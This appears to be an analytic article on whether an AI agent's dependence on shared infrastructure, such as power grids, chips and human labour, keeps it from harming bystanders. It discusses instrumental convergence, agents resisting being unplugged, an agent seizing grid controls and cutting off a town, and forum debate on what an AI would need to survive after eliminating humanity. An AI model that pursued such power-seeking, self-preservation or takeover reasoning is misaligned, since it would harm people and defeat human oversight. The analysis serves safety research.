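# Dependence on shared infrastructure as a restraint on collateral damage by AI agents

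## The claim that an agent will not damage what it needs

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little human direction. Those actions can have side effects that hurt people the agent has no interest in hurting. But agents also need electricity, networks, data, equipment and human labour, and other people rely on most of the same things. An agent that damages these shared resources may ruin its own work, so its dependence on them gives it a reason not to damage them, called restraint from dependence. This restraint is attractive as a safeguard because it requires no goodwill from the agent, but how much it protects bystanders varies greatly from case to case.

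Suppose a company's agent is running a long computing job in a data centre that shares a regional electricity grid with a town. The grid operator has asked the data centre to use less power in the evenings, when households use the most. If the agent ignored this request and ran every machine through the evening, the job would finish sooner, but the extra load might overload a substation and black out both the data centre and the town.

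The grid in this case is shared infrastructure, meaning the systems that both the agent and other people rely on: power, networks, data, supply chains, and the people who run them. A blackout in the town would be collateral damage, which is harm to others that the agent causes while pursuing its task but does not aim at. The agent is indifferent to the townspeople if its objective gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to them. An indifferent agent would not go out of its way to cut off the town's power, but it also would not give up a minute of computing to keep the town supplied.

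Even an agent that does not value a working power grid for its own sake may have an instrumental reason to avoid a blackout, because it wants to finish a job that needs power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes an instrumentally rational person as one who adopts suitable means to her ends. The argument for restraint applies this description to AI agents.

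### The argument in premises

The argument that the agent will leave the grid alone needs six premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. The agent has a goal that takes time to reach. If the job had finished a minute ago, a blackout would cost the agent nothing.
2. Over that time the goal requires a resource R, in this case power from the grid. An agent whose job ran in another region would have no stake in this grid.
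3. The action would damage R. If the overload could cut only the lines into the town, and the data centre's own supply would hold, the agent could cause the blackout and keep computing.
4. The agent foresees the damage. An agent that knew nothing about the substation would take the step as readily as if it were safe.
5. Nothing else can do R's work. With generators on site, the agent could do without the grid for as long as the fuel lasted.
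6. The loss outweighs the gain. If the blackout would last ten minutes and the extra computing would save a week, the step would pay even with the blackout counted in.

Therefore the agent refrains from the action.

Even if a premise is false, the agent might not cause the blackout. It might hold back because its developers trained it to respect the operator's limits, or because it expects the company to switch it off if it breaks them. But its dependence no longer supports the conclusion that it will hold back, so anyone judging the agent needs other evidence for that.

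The premises must also all hold for the same action at the same time. AI systems do need electricity, but this shows only that the goal requires the resource. The same goes for the broadest version of the argument, which substitutes humanity for R and concludes that an AI that killed everyone would doom itself. Lorell illustrates how narrow the need can be with a baker who cares only about a cake. The baker needs the oven and looks after it while the cake bakes, but would not mind if it were a lump of molten metal ten minutes after the cake is done.

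Most of the premises are matters of degree. The step in the example only risks an outage, so the agent has to weigh a possible loss against a fairly certain gain. Its decision will depend on how likely the outage is and how long the repair would take.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to look after resources

The six premises apply to any goal that takes time and requires R. This generality comes from an older line of thought about AI, which people mostly used to show that AI systems would be dangerous.

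Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It cannot win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both, and its goal does not require it to get them honestly. In the *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) added that such systems do not, to begin with, care whom they hurt in getting resources.

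Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, he pointed out, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them. The same applies to restraint, since an agent can spare the grid because its plans require it, without feeling any attachment to the grid.

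An agent's reasons for taking resources and for looking after them come from the same comparison, between how well it could achieve its goal with the grid's power and how well without it. If the agent estimates that it would do better with the power, it has a reason to obtain that power if it lacks it, and to keep the grid working if it already uses it. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains why the chess robot would resist the person trying to unplug it, then says that the same reasoning leads it to prevent damage to itself or loss of its resources. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should therefore expect AI agents both to grasp for resources and to take some care of the ones they use, and anyone who relies on that care has accepted the argument for the grasping.

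Omohundro expects self-protective systems to store their data redundantly, spread it over different places and copy themselves, so that no single loss is catastrophic. He also expects them to use energy more efficiently. Each of these measures makes the agent less dependent on any one grid. An agent that took its power supply seriously would therefore work towards having substitutes for R, contrary to the premise that there are none. The more it succeeded, the less reason it would have to spare the substation that the town also relies on.

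Bostrom also notes that an agent without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. This limit on the thesis also applies to protecting resources, which means giving something up (in the example, the use of the machines every evening). An agent will sometimes do better to let something it uses break.

### How far such reasoning predicts behaviour

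In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how much one can predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. His agent faces a decision tree, a branching map of choices and chance events leading to a set of possible outcomes. The agent has more power at one position in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the outcomes from the first. To represent ignorance about goals, Tarsney assigns the agent's utilities (the numbers that say how good it finds each outcome) at random, with no bias towards any particular outcome. He then asks which branch the agent will take.

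Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A ranking of options is weakly convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. He proves strict convergence when one option leaves open everything the other does and more, and absolute convergence when it widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might.

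This gives fair support to a modest version of the claim about the grid. The reasoning is strongest against pointless destruction of a resource the agent is using. Suppose the agent could wreck the substation but would gain nothing by it. If it leaves the substation alone today, it can still wreck it tomorrow, so, with some idealisation, it keeps every option it would have had after the damage and also has the options that need power. Most goals would then give the agent a reason to avoid the damage, or at least no reason to cause it.

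In the example, though, running through the evening peak makes an early finish possible, and holding back gives that up for a safer supply. Neither option offers everything the other does. Tarsney accepts that most real choices, if not all, involve trade-offs like this, and he proves that no complete ranking by power can avoid them. His proof uses a choice with four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfectly good and one terrible should rule out the terrible one, which makes a good result certain; the second option would give a good result a probability of only 5/6. An agent that wants one outcome and has no use for the others should choose the second option, which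 gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/3. An observer who does not know which kind of agent is choosing cannot say which option it is more likely to take.

The data centre offers the same contrast. If the company will accept results at any time this month, the main risk is a blackout that kills the job, so the agent has every reason to hold back. If the results are worthless unless they arrive before a competitor's, the agent may do better to risk damaging the substation. The two agents need the grid equally, so a list of their needs would not reveal this difference, which comes from their goals.

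Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because almost any goal would make such power attractive. He concludes that it may predict relatively little about agents in a world of many competing powers. An agent running jobs in somebody else's data centre is in that kind of world. He also does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

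Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals, and that what serves one goal may not serve the whole set. That depends on what the other goals are and how much weight each has. He is criticising the argument that agents will resist being switched off, but the point also applies to dependence on infrastructure. An agent told to finish the job and also to minimise the electricity bill has less reason to protect the evening supply than its need for power suggests. Another goal could also protect the town directly, for instance if the agent gave weight to what the residents want, but that protection would not come from dependence.

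An agent may have a reason to protect the infrastructure it needs and still not act on it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will pursue those things, and holds that the second may be harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that an idealised incentive does not show that a learned system will act on it, let alone succeed. Both works make the point about power-seeking and other dangerous behaviour, where it is reassuring, but it also weakens the case for expecting restraint. An agent that depends on the power grid can still overload it because its training never taught it to look that far ahead.

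### Sparing a resource, controlling it, and valuing the people who use it

The agent can spare the grid simply by not overloading it. The townspeople keep their electricity because they are on the same wires as the data centre, whether or not the agent knows they exist.

Taking control of the grid serves the same need and can leave the town worse off. Suppose the agent gained control of the operator's switching equipment. It could then run every machine through the peak and prevent the overload by disconnecting the town. All six premises would still hold for the overload, and the agent would still avoid it, but the residents would have no electricity even though the substation was undamaged. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that humanity faces this kind of threat, because a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want the resources people depend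 on for its own use. An agent may prefer to buy what it needs, but in the model that Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, it trades only as long as trading leaves it better off than taking. The severity of the conflict depends partly on scarcity. Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's, and the grid probably has enough electricity for everyone at three in the morning, though not at the evening peak.

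Valuing the people who use the grid, by contrast, does not depend on the agent's needs. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes an event's instrumental value as depending on what the agent expects to follow from it, whereas something with terminal value is good whatever happens later. An agent that gave terminal value to the residents' safety would have a reason to avoid the blackout even if it had its own generators, and even after the job was done.

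While the agent needs the grid and cannot control it, an agent that values the residents and an indifferent one may behave identically. Months of good conduct in the data centre would then be weak evidence of which kind the company has. Bostrom closes his paper with a warning about a superintelligence that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people because cooperation yields more digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying the human species, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". To find out which kind of agent it has, the company would have to test it, preferably in simulation, in a situation where a blackout in the town would not interfere with the agent's work.

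## Listing what the agent needs and how long it can do without it

The argument for restraint is stated in terms of a single resource, R, but a working agent needs many things at once, and most of those depend on other things. The agent's dependency chain is everything it needs, directly or indirectly. Anyone judging the agent has to map this chain first, because damage that leaves the whole chain intact does not affect the agent.

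An analyst can trace what an agent depends on by starting with the task and its likely length, listing whatever would stop the work if it disappeared, and then doing the same for each item on the list. A data centre needs electricity, the grid needs power plants and people in a control room, and a gas-fired plant needs a pipeline, which needs wells. Repeating this step long enough would bring in most of the economy.

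Buffer time is how long the agent can keep working after a supply stops, using stocks, spares and backups. If the buffer is longer than the rest of the task, the item can come off the list, so an agent with two hours of work left does not need to list a chip factory.

Buffers add up along a supply chain, and the agent can run only until the first chain it depends on runs out. Suppose some gas wells fail, and the gas already in the pipeline keeps a power plant running for one more day. If the data centre then has two days of diesel, the agent has three days in all. But the same blackout might stop the pumps that supply the data centre's cooling water. If those pumps have no generator, the agent has only one day, and the diesel is of little use.

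### Three agents

The table gives the chains for three agents. The first writes code for an afternoon on a rented virtual machine, a share of a cloud company's server that behaves like a separate computer. The second runs a small business for several months, buying goods and services. The third is a population of AI systems that fills several data centres and has years of work to do.

| | Coding agent | Business agent | AI population |
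| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Supply to the rented machine and to the servers running its model | The same, plus power for suppliers and customers | Power plants and lines for whole sites |
| Cooling | The cloud company's | The cloud company's, plus cold storage for some goods | Chillers, pumps and often water |
| Network | Links to its model and its code | Links to banks, shops and customers | Links between chips, buildings and sites |
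| Credentials and money | Access keys and an account in credit | Bank account, contracts, logins that expire | Control of the machines, and income or stockpiles |
| Data | The code and the packages it uses | Orders, prices, customer records | Model files and backups |
| Spare parts | None of its own | Few of its own, many at its suppliers | Chips, processors, network cards, pumps |
| Chip supply | None | Almost none | Factories, after some years |
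| People | The user who set the task | Suppliers, drivers, customers, bank staff | Technicians, grid staff, gas crews, chip engineers |

The coding agent's model may run in a different region from its rented machine, so a blackout in either place can stop it. But if the code is backed up, the cloud company can restart the job elsewhere, perhaps within minutes, so the agent hardly depends on any particular grid.

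The business agent may be able to last longer without electricity than without its bank account or the people it relies on. If it holds $9,000 and spends $300 a day, it can go 30 days without income, but if the bank freezes its account, its purchases stop within the hour. It also needs people to deliver and buy its goods, and a stockpile of goods cannot replace them for long.

Of the three, only the AI population seriously needs spare parts and chip factories. It is also the hardest to relocate, because few places could take on several data centres' worth of work. Most published arguments about dependence concern systems of this kind, as do the figures below.

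### Fuel stocks and unattended power plants

Backup generators at a data centre usually have enough fuel for half a day to a few days, after which a tanker has to refill them. Fuel stocks at power plants vary much more. A nuclear reactor carries its fuel in its core and typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings. A coal plant may have weeks of coal in its yard. Gas plants mostly burn gas as it arrives, so their reserve is whatever the pipelines and storage sites already hold.

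That cushion is real but short. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), an inquiry by the US energy regulator FERC and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, into a winter storm in Texas and neighbouring states, notes that gas in the pipes and in storage could delay the effect of falling production on power plants. Texas later passed a law requiring its grid operator to buy winter reserve services from plants with on-site fuel, a second fuel, or supply arrangements good for "several days", suggesting that even several days of supply would be an improvement for a gas plant.

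A plant that has fuel may still need staff to run. Some contributors to online forums on AI risk say, without citing any trial, that hydroelectric and nuclear plants could run unattended for weeks or months, and solar panels indefinitely. Weeks or months is believable for a single plant in calm conditions, but a plant on a public grid also depends on what happens on the rest of the grid.

Early on 15 February 2021, power plants across Texas were failing in the cold while demand was near its winter record. The grid's frequency, which shows whether supply matches demand, began to fall. At one point the operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 megawatts of further generation from disconnecting itself, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. They prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off customers. Automatic switches might have cut off some customers anyway, so nobody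 can say for sure what would have happened with no one in the control room. Still, on a bad night a grid may be able to run without its operators for only a few minutes, and even a reactor with 18 months of fuel will generally shut itself down if the grid collapses.

### How many chips would still work

Chips last far longer. Most large AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs). In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe running 128 of them for a year as a working service. They bought all the hardware second-hand and tested the GPUs for weak units. They logged 58 incidents. Resets cleared 50 of them, and the other eight required replacing one GPU, two network cards and five central processors (CPUs).

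Eight failures among 128 GPUs gives the yearly failure rate that the team reports, 6.25 per cent. If a share *p* of a cluster fails each year and nobody replaces anything, the number of chips still working after *t* years is

N(t) = 100,000 × (1 − p)^t

for a cluster that starts with 100,000. At 6.25 per cent this leaves about 93,750 chips after one year, 82,400 after three and 72,400 after five.

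This is probably too optimistic for a cluster that nobody repairs. Each server in the study had eight GPUs and two CPUs, with four GPUs attached to each CPU. If the staff had not replaced the five CPUs that failed, 20 healthy GPUs might have sat idle. Adding the one GPU that failed gives a loss of 21 out of 128, or 16.4 per cent in a year. At that rate, only about 40,800 of the 100,000 chips would be usable after five years. Five failed CPUs, all second-hand, are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show why a list should include someone who can open a server and replace a part.

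Other sources give a wide range of failure rates. The Titan supercomputer in Tennessee ran more than 18,000 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses its records to set a failure rate of about 0.3 a year. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, covers 19,319 GPUs, of which 4,220, or 22 per cent, had a first failure in nearly seven years. The *GATE* figure looks much too high for this purpose, because a steady loss of 30 per cent a year would have left only about 8 per cent without a failure over seven years. It comes from an average life of 2.8 years before failure, which may leave out the many units that never failed. If every GPU in the *SSH-Net* data had run for the full seven years, the loss would be about 3.5 per cent a year. Many ran for less, so the true rate was somewhat higher.

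For newer chips, the best-known failure record comes from Meta's 54-day training run of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. If every one of those faults had permanently disabled a chip, the annual failure rate would be about 9 per cent.

| Yearly loss | Basis | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
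| 3.5% | Titan, first failures, low estimate | 96,500 | 89,900 | 83,700 |
| 6.25% | 128 second-hand GPUs, all failed parts | 93,750 | 82,400 | 72,400 |
| 9% | Llama 3 run, if every GPU fault were fatal | 91,000 | 75,400 | 62,400 |
| 16.4% | 128 second-hand GPUs, if dead CPUs stayed in place | 83,600 | 58,400 | 40,800 |
| 30% | Titan, as *GATE* reads it | 70,000 | 34,300 | 16,800 |

The formula assumes that old chips fail no faster than young ones, so the five-year column is the least certain. Chip survival also depends on cooling. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Goedecke reads Titan's survival curves as showing that over 95 per cent of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of each cabinet still worked at three years. At six years, between just over 60 and more than 90 per cent still worked, depending on how close they sat to the cold air. An agent that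 loses some of its cooling may therefore lose chips faster.

Goedecke was responding to a popular claim that AI chips last at most three years under heavy use. He traced it to an anonymous interviewee, quoted by an anonymous investor on social media. He counters it with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full use, and a February 2026 remark by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU from 2020. Both companies benefit if their hardware seems durable, but the claim they contradict has hardly any support.

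Published service lives often reflect accounting practice or profitability rather than how long the hardware can physically run. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* describes six years as the emerging standard for AI servers in company accounts. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a chip becomes uneconomical once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output would sell for. An owner who can buy new chips can use these figures to decide when to replace old ones. An agent that cannot buy any would keep the old ones running for as long as they worked and it had electricity for them.

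### Working chips and a working job

A cluster can be unable to finish a job even when most of its chips are working. Large training runs divide one calculation among thousands of chips that have to keep in step, so a single failure can stop them all. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with network links that last five years on average, the first failure would interrupt the job in less than half an hour. At that rate, 100,000 links would produce about 20,000 failures a year, or one every 26 minutes.

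Software can deal with much of this by saving progress and restarting. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the company Lablup's record of a training run on 504 recent GPUs, reports that automatic restarts eventually resumed the job in a third of the cases where the system tried them, compared with an eighth for manual recovery. Restarts could not fix lasting faults, and the cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares. Many jobs also need far less coordination than training does. If the AI population mostly answers questions or writes code, each copy of the model may need only a handful of chips, and losing one group does not affect the others.

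Even so, unattended machines deteriorate in ways that a count of dead chips doesn't show. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for 855 days. The average server was available 99.5 per cent of the time, with engineers on hand to reset machines and replace GPUs that kept failing. During testing, one memory fault lasted 17 days because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset. GPUs caused none of the eight outages that took down the whole system. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power.

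Network parts also fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports Alibaba figures in which 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and switches fail each month, and 0.051 per cent of the switches have a critical error or crash. Those rates are lower than most of the chip rates above, but a failed switch can cut off every server connected to it. An assessor should therefore ask how many chips depend on each part as well as how often it fails.

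### The dispute over how short the list is

People who write about AI risk disagree about how much of this an AI population would need. AI Impacts, a research group, published a post defending the broadest version of the argument, that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. The grid has many parts that can break, and people make and install the replacements. By the post's figures, GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Only a few companies can do each step, and much of their knowledge is held by engineers who learned it on the job. Other organisations have struggled to copy it.

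Several forum contributors think the list is much shorter. They say running one or two data centres is not very complicated, and the AI needs only one working site. With people gone, it could use the fuel, spares and electricity that used to serve millions. It might also prepare by storing energy or building next to a nuclear plant. It would not need a chip factory on the first day, only good reason to expect one before its chips wore out. A reader of the AI Impacts post similarly complained that the author had listed the AI's problems without trying to solve them as the AI would, and so had overlooked obvious partial remedies.

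The two sides disagree partly because they have different lengths of time in mind. Over six months the chip supply chain hardly matters, since even if the cluster lost 16.4 per cent of its chips a year, it would still have over 90 per cent of them. After ten years it would have about 17 per cent left, or 52 per cent at the lower rate of 6.25 per cent a year. For chips, the short list is about right for an AI that needs to keep running for months, but one that needs to run for decades also needs the chip factories or a substitute for them.

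The short list is less convincing about electricity and repairs. A coal pile that lasts 30 days at full output would last 300 days at a tenth of that output, but many plants cannot run that low. If most customers vanished at once, supply would exceed demand, and the grid could collapse without careful handling. The forum contributors answer that an AI in control of the equipment could shut down unneeded parts in an orderly way. That might work if the AI had that control and nothing important needed a person on site.

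Some evidence supports the long list's point about skills. At Lablup's cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared when about 60 servers worked together, though tests on two to four servers had shown no sign of it. Five organisations pooled their monitoring data to find the cause, and Lablup believes that none of them could have isolated it alone. But capable AI systems might be good at this kind of diagnosis. Physical repairs, such as changing a failed CPU or clearing ice from a valve, are harder for them.

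### The link that Texas missed

Both sides of that dispute assume that someone can write the list down. The Texas blackout shows that experienced people can leave out something important. From 15 to 18 February 2021, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the grid stable. At the worst point, the cuts reached 20,000 megawatts. The utilities had plans that spared critical users such as hospitals and police stations, but most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the critical lists. Some of the cuts therefore hit sites that supplied gas to power plants when Texas badly needed their electricity.

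ERCOT did not anticipate this, partly because the utilities, not ERCOT, carried out the cuts. The state's form for claiming critical status may also have contributed by discouraging gas producers from applying, since it said that it did not apply to "field services".

The missing link made the crisis worse but did not start it. The main cause was freezing at the power plants and in the gas fields. The inquiry gives two figures for the share of the fall in gas production caused by loss of power, 23.5 and 21.5 per cent, but both include outages from power lines that the weather brought down. Nobody knows what share came from the ordered cuts. Sixty per cent of the gas-fired units that ran short of fuel had trouble before the cuts began.

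Other dependencies were just as easy to overlook. Gas wells bring up water, which collects in tanks until a truck takes it away. When icy roads kept the trucks away, the wells could shut down automatically once the tanks were full, so a gas plant's buffer time depended partly on the size of the waste-water tanks and the condition of rural roads. Power cuts also lowered the water pressure in several cities, which could leave a data centre short of cooling water even if it had plenty of diesel.

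In June 2021 Texas set up a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain and update the map every year. Before then, an agent working from the utilities' lists could have cut power to a gas field without expecting any effect on its own supply, so its need for the grid would not have restrained it.

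## Checking whether the harm falls on something the agent uses

After listing what the agent needs, an assessor compares the list with what the agent might damage. A simple mathematical model shows what can happen to a place that the agent neither cares about nor needs intact.

### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide a universe into *n* regions. Region *i* is in some state sᵢ, and at each time step the agent chooses an action for every region. It also divides a pool of resources among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it sends there, and each action returns some resources to the pool. Resources can be energy, materials, machines or techniques. Regions affect one another only through this pool.

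The agent cares about the final state of the universe, which it scores region by region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region ends up in. Its only reason to act there is then to get resources to use elsewhere.

An action is "null" if it returns nothing beyond the resources the agent put in. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that never loses resources and at some point gains some. This definition is meant to cover projects that recover the resources put into them, such as building solar panels. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

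Theorem 2 of the paper compares two ways of running the rest of the universe. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Let *b* be a plan for those other regions, and *c* a cheap lunch in region *i*. Suppose that:

1. *c* uses only resources that *b* leaves free;
2. *c* supplies the resources that *b* needs;
3. U(b) > u.

Then, if the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal strategy includes at least one non-null action there. This is because whatever happens in region *i* adds the same constant to the score, so *b* and *c* together beat any strategy that takes nothing from the region.

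The theorem guarantees that an agent will take something from a region it is indifferent to whenever that yields resources it can use. The agent might strip the region, but it could also do something harmless, like putting solar panels on waste ground. How much it takes depends on how much it can use.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects a superintelligent machine to leave people alone must show that collecting the resources around them would use more than it yields. They find this implausible. An average square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day (about 3 kilowatt-hours) and holds another 100 million joules in living matter. Richer resources elsewhere would not protect people, since the agent could take both. An agent on a rented virtual machine can't collect sunlight or burn forests, so it has no use for these resources. It might, however,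 gain more than it uses by taking spare computing time or the electricity a town uses in the evening.

### Four bits, and then one the agent needs

The paper illustrates the theorem with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. The agent can also use a unit of energy to flip one bit per region between 0 and 1. Its score for a region is the number of 1s there times a weight, and a weight of zero means the agent is indifferent to that region.

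Suppose people live in region h, which has four ordered bits, all 1s, and the agent is indifferent to h. Region v has four 0s, and the agent earns a point for each one it turns into a 1. The agent burns all four bits in h to set all four in v, for 4 points. Without h, it would have to burn two of the bits in v to set the other two, for 2 points. So U(b) is 4 and *u* is 2, and the theorem applies.

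A little concern for h would not change this. Suppose each 1 left in h were worth *w* points. Burning all four would then score 4, and leaving them alone would score 2 + 4*w*, so the agent would still burn them if *w* were less than a half. The paper's Theorem 3 gives the same threshold here. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that human designers would presumably choose these weights and could give the human region a large one. He also finds the results unsurprising, and compares them to his own daily grinding of coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him. Both are reasonable objections to using the model as evidence that AI will be dangerous. But if the designers did choose a large weight, the agent would spare the people in h because of its values, not because of its dependence.

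The agent does not need anything in h to stay intact. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention that the agent's "death" could be represented by taking away all its useful actions once certain regions enter certain states, but they call such devices ad hoc and do not work through an example. The milder dependence below is an addition to their model. Suppose the agent can set bits in v only while the fourth bit in h, the key bit, is intact.

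| Step | h, as in the paper | v, as in the paper | h, with a key bit | v, with a key bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1111 | 0000 | 1111 | 0000 |
| 1 | X111 | 0000 | X111 | 0000 |
| 2 | XX11 | 1000 | XX11 | 1000 |
| 3 | XXX1 | 1100 | XXX1 | 1100 |
| 4 | XXXX | 1110 | XXX1 | 1110 |
| 5 | XXXX | 1111 | XXX1 or XXXX | 1110 |

The agent now burns three bits, sets three and spares the fourth. If it burned the key bit after setting only two, it would finish with 2 points instead of 3. So the agent does need h, and gives up a point because of it, but this need protects only one bit in four. The agent still burns the other three, which are right beside the key bit in the same region.

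One of those three losses was unnecessary. The agent will never set the last 0 in v, so it could burn that bit instead of one in h and still score 3. Its goal gives it no reason to prefer either plan.

Nothing protects the key bit after the last move. The agent has no use for the unit of energy it would get from burning the bit, so it scores the same whether it burns the bit or leaves it. If it had enough other uses for energy, it would burn the bit as soon as it had set the third one in v.

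### Whether an unsure agent would be gentle

The agent in this example knows exactly which bit it needs. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that real agents would not, and that this changes the conclusion. Neyer, who used to work on data centre reliability at Google, identifies three simplifications in the model: the agent knows everything, it exists separately from its resources, and its resources never decay. He accepts that dropping any one of these would make little difference. But if all three are dropped, the agent is a machine made of parts that break, in a world it only partly understands, and it could destroy itself by accident.

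Such an agent has to work out what it depends on. If it needs a power plant, it presumably needs the people who run the plant, and perhaps the people who supply them. Neyer suspects that no agent could compute the full answer. An agent that counts too many things as dependencies gives up some resources it could have used, while one that counts too few may destroy itself. Making copies would not remove the danger, because two copies in different data centres might each decide the other was faulty. He concludes that the agent may end up extremely gentle, and that its safest course is to support all the complex agents around it.

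In the comments on Neyer's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that an advanced AI could probably solve most of these problems. It might not fully trust its copies, but it could trust them far more than it trusted anyone else, and treat them well while turning on the rest of the world. He granted that the argument works against suddenly killing all humans, though not against gradually automating their work. He was more interested in which capability an AI would need before breakdown stopped being a serious risk to it.

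Donald Hobson, another commenter, thought Neyer had replaced an all-knowing AI with a stupid one. He argued that a capable AI would know it needed electricity and would leave the power plants alone until it had something better, and that it would also have a very good idea of which agents it wanted to support. Hobson saw a contradiction in an AI that was too scared of an exact copy of itself to make one, yet was happy to rely on humans with completely different goals.

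Aaro Salosensaari defended Neyer, arguing that saying "if I were an AI, I could solve this" assumes a lot about how the AI works and what it knows. For an AI, checking that a copy of itself still shares its goals looks much like the problem of aligning AI with human goals, which people have found very hard. An AI would also need a great deal of computing power just to model the economy that keeps one data centre running.

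Neyer and Salosensaari are more convincing than Hobson about breakdown. Hobson's AI consists of nanomachines and estimates its chance of breaking down at around 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure he gives no argument for. Agents that run on today's hardware do break and need people to fix them, though this doesn't mean they would be gentle.

In one of Salosensaari's examples, an AI that knew data centres only as places to upload itself might fill all of them, leaving itself no spare computing power and making it harder for people to produce more. In another, an AI might try to replace the economy behind chip production, fail, and wreck that economy in the attempt. Both AIs are more dangerous because they don't know what they depend on. To be careful, an agent has to know that it might be missing something about the thing it is about to damage.

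### What uncertainty protects

An agent that knows its knowledge is incomplete has a reason to be careful, but the reason is much stronger for some things than for others. The agent in the data centre can be nearly certain that it needs the substation. It may think there is a fair chance it needs an unfamiliar pumping station nearby. It has almost no reason to think it needs a village on another continent with no connection to its power, suppliers or staff. If all three were equally hard to spare, the agent might spare the pumping station because of its uncertainty, but probably not the village.

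Neyer could answer that even a tiny chance matters when the agent's survival is at stake. But the village might also one day produce someone who switches the agent off, and an agent that worries about every remote way to die would have to worry about that too. On balance, these remote possibilities may not favour leaving the village alone. Hobson's point about copies applies here, since an agent that fears its own copies has at least as much reason to fear people.

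The agent can also reduce its uncertainty about what it uses by reading grid maps, asking an engineer, or switching something off for a minute to see what happens, although such a test can itself do harm. As the agent learns more, its caution comes closer to covering only what it uses.

In a later post, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, Neyer adds that no AI can predict a chaotic world very far ahead, so keeping humans around might be a good hedge, because they face very different risks from its own. This argument supports keeping some people alive more than it supports protecting any particular town. One reader suggested that an AI would keep those people in a prison or a zoo. Another pointed out that an AI could guard against breakdown by adding redundancy, for instance by leaving many of its disk drives switched off as spares.

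In theory, designers could build an agent that is cautious about everything unfamiliar. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to a set of possible models of the world. If it is "95% pessimistic", it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds 95 per cent, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. Because such an agent would rarely try anything new, it can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human.

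Cohen and Hutter prove that, with suitable settings, this agent will very probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The designers do not need to list the events in advance. Roughly, nothing in the agent's experience rules out that a new event would end its rewards, so the agent plans as if the event might.

This is close to the general gentleness that Neyer hopes for, but it comes from the worst-case rule. An agent that weighs outcomes by their probability could have the same doubts and still take the risk. The guarantee also doesn't cover harms with a precedent, so if the agent's history already includes a blackout in the town, the theorem does not rule out another. The exact version needs far too much computation to run, though Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations would keep its benefits.

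### The same argument about species

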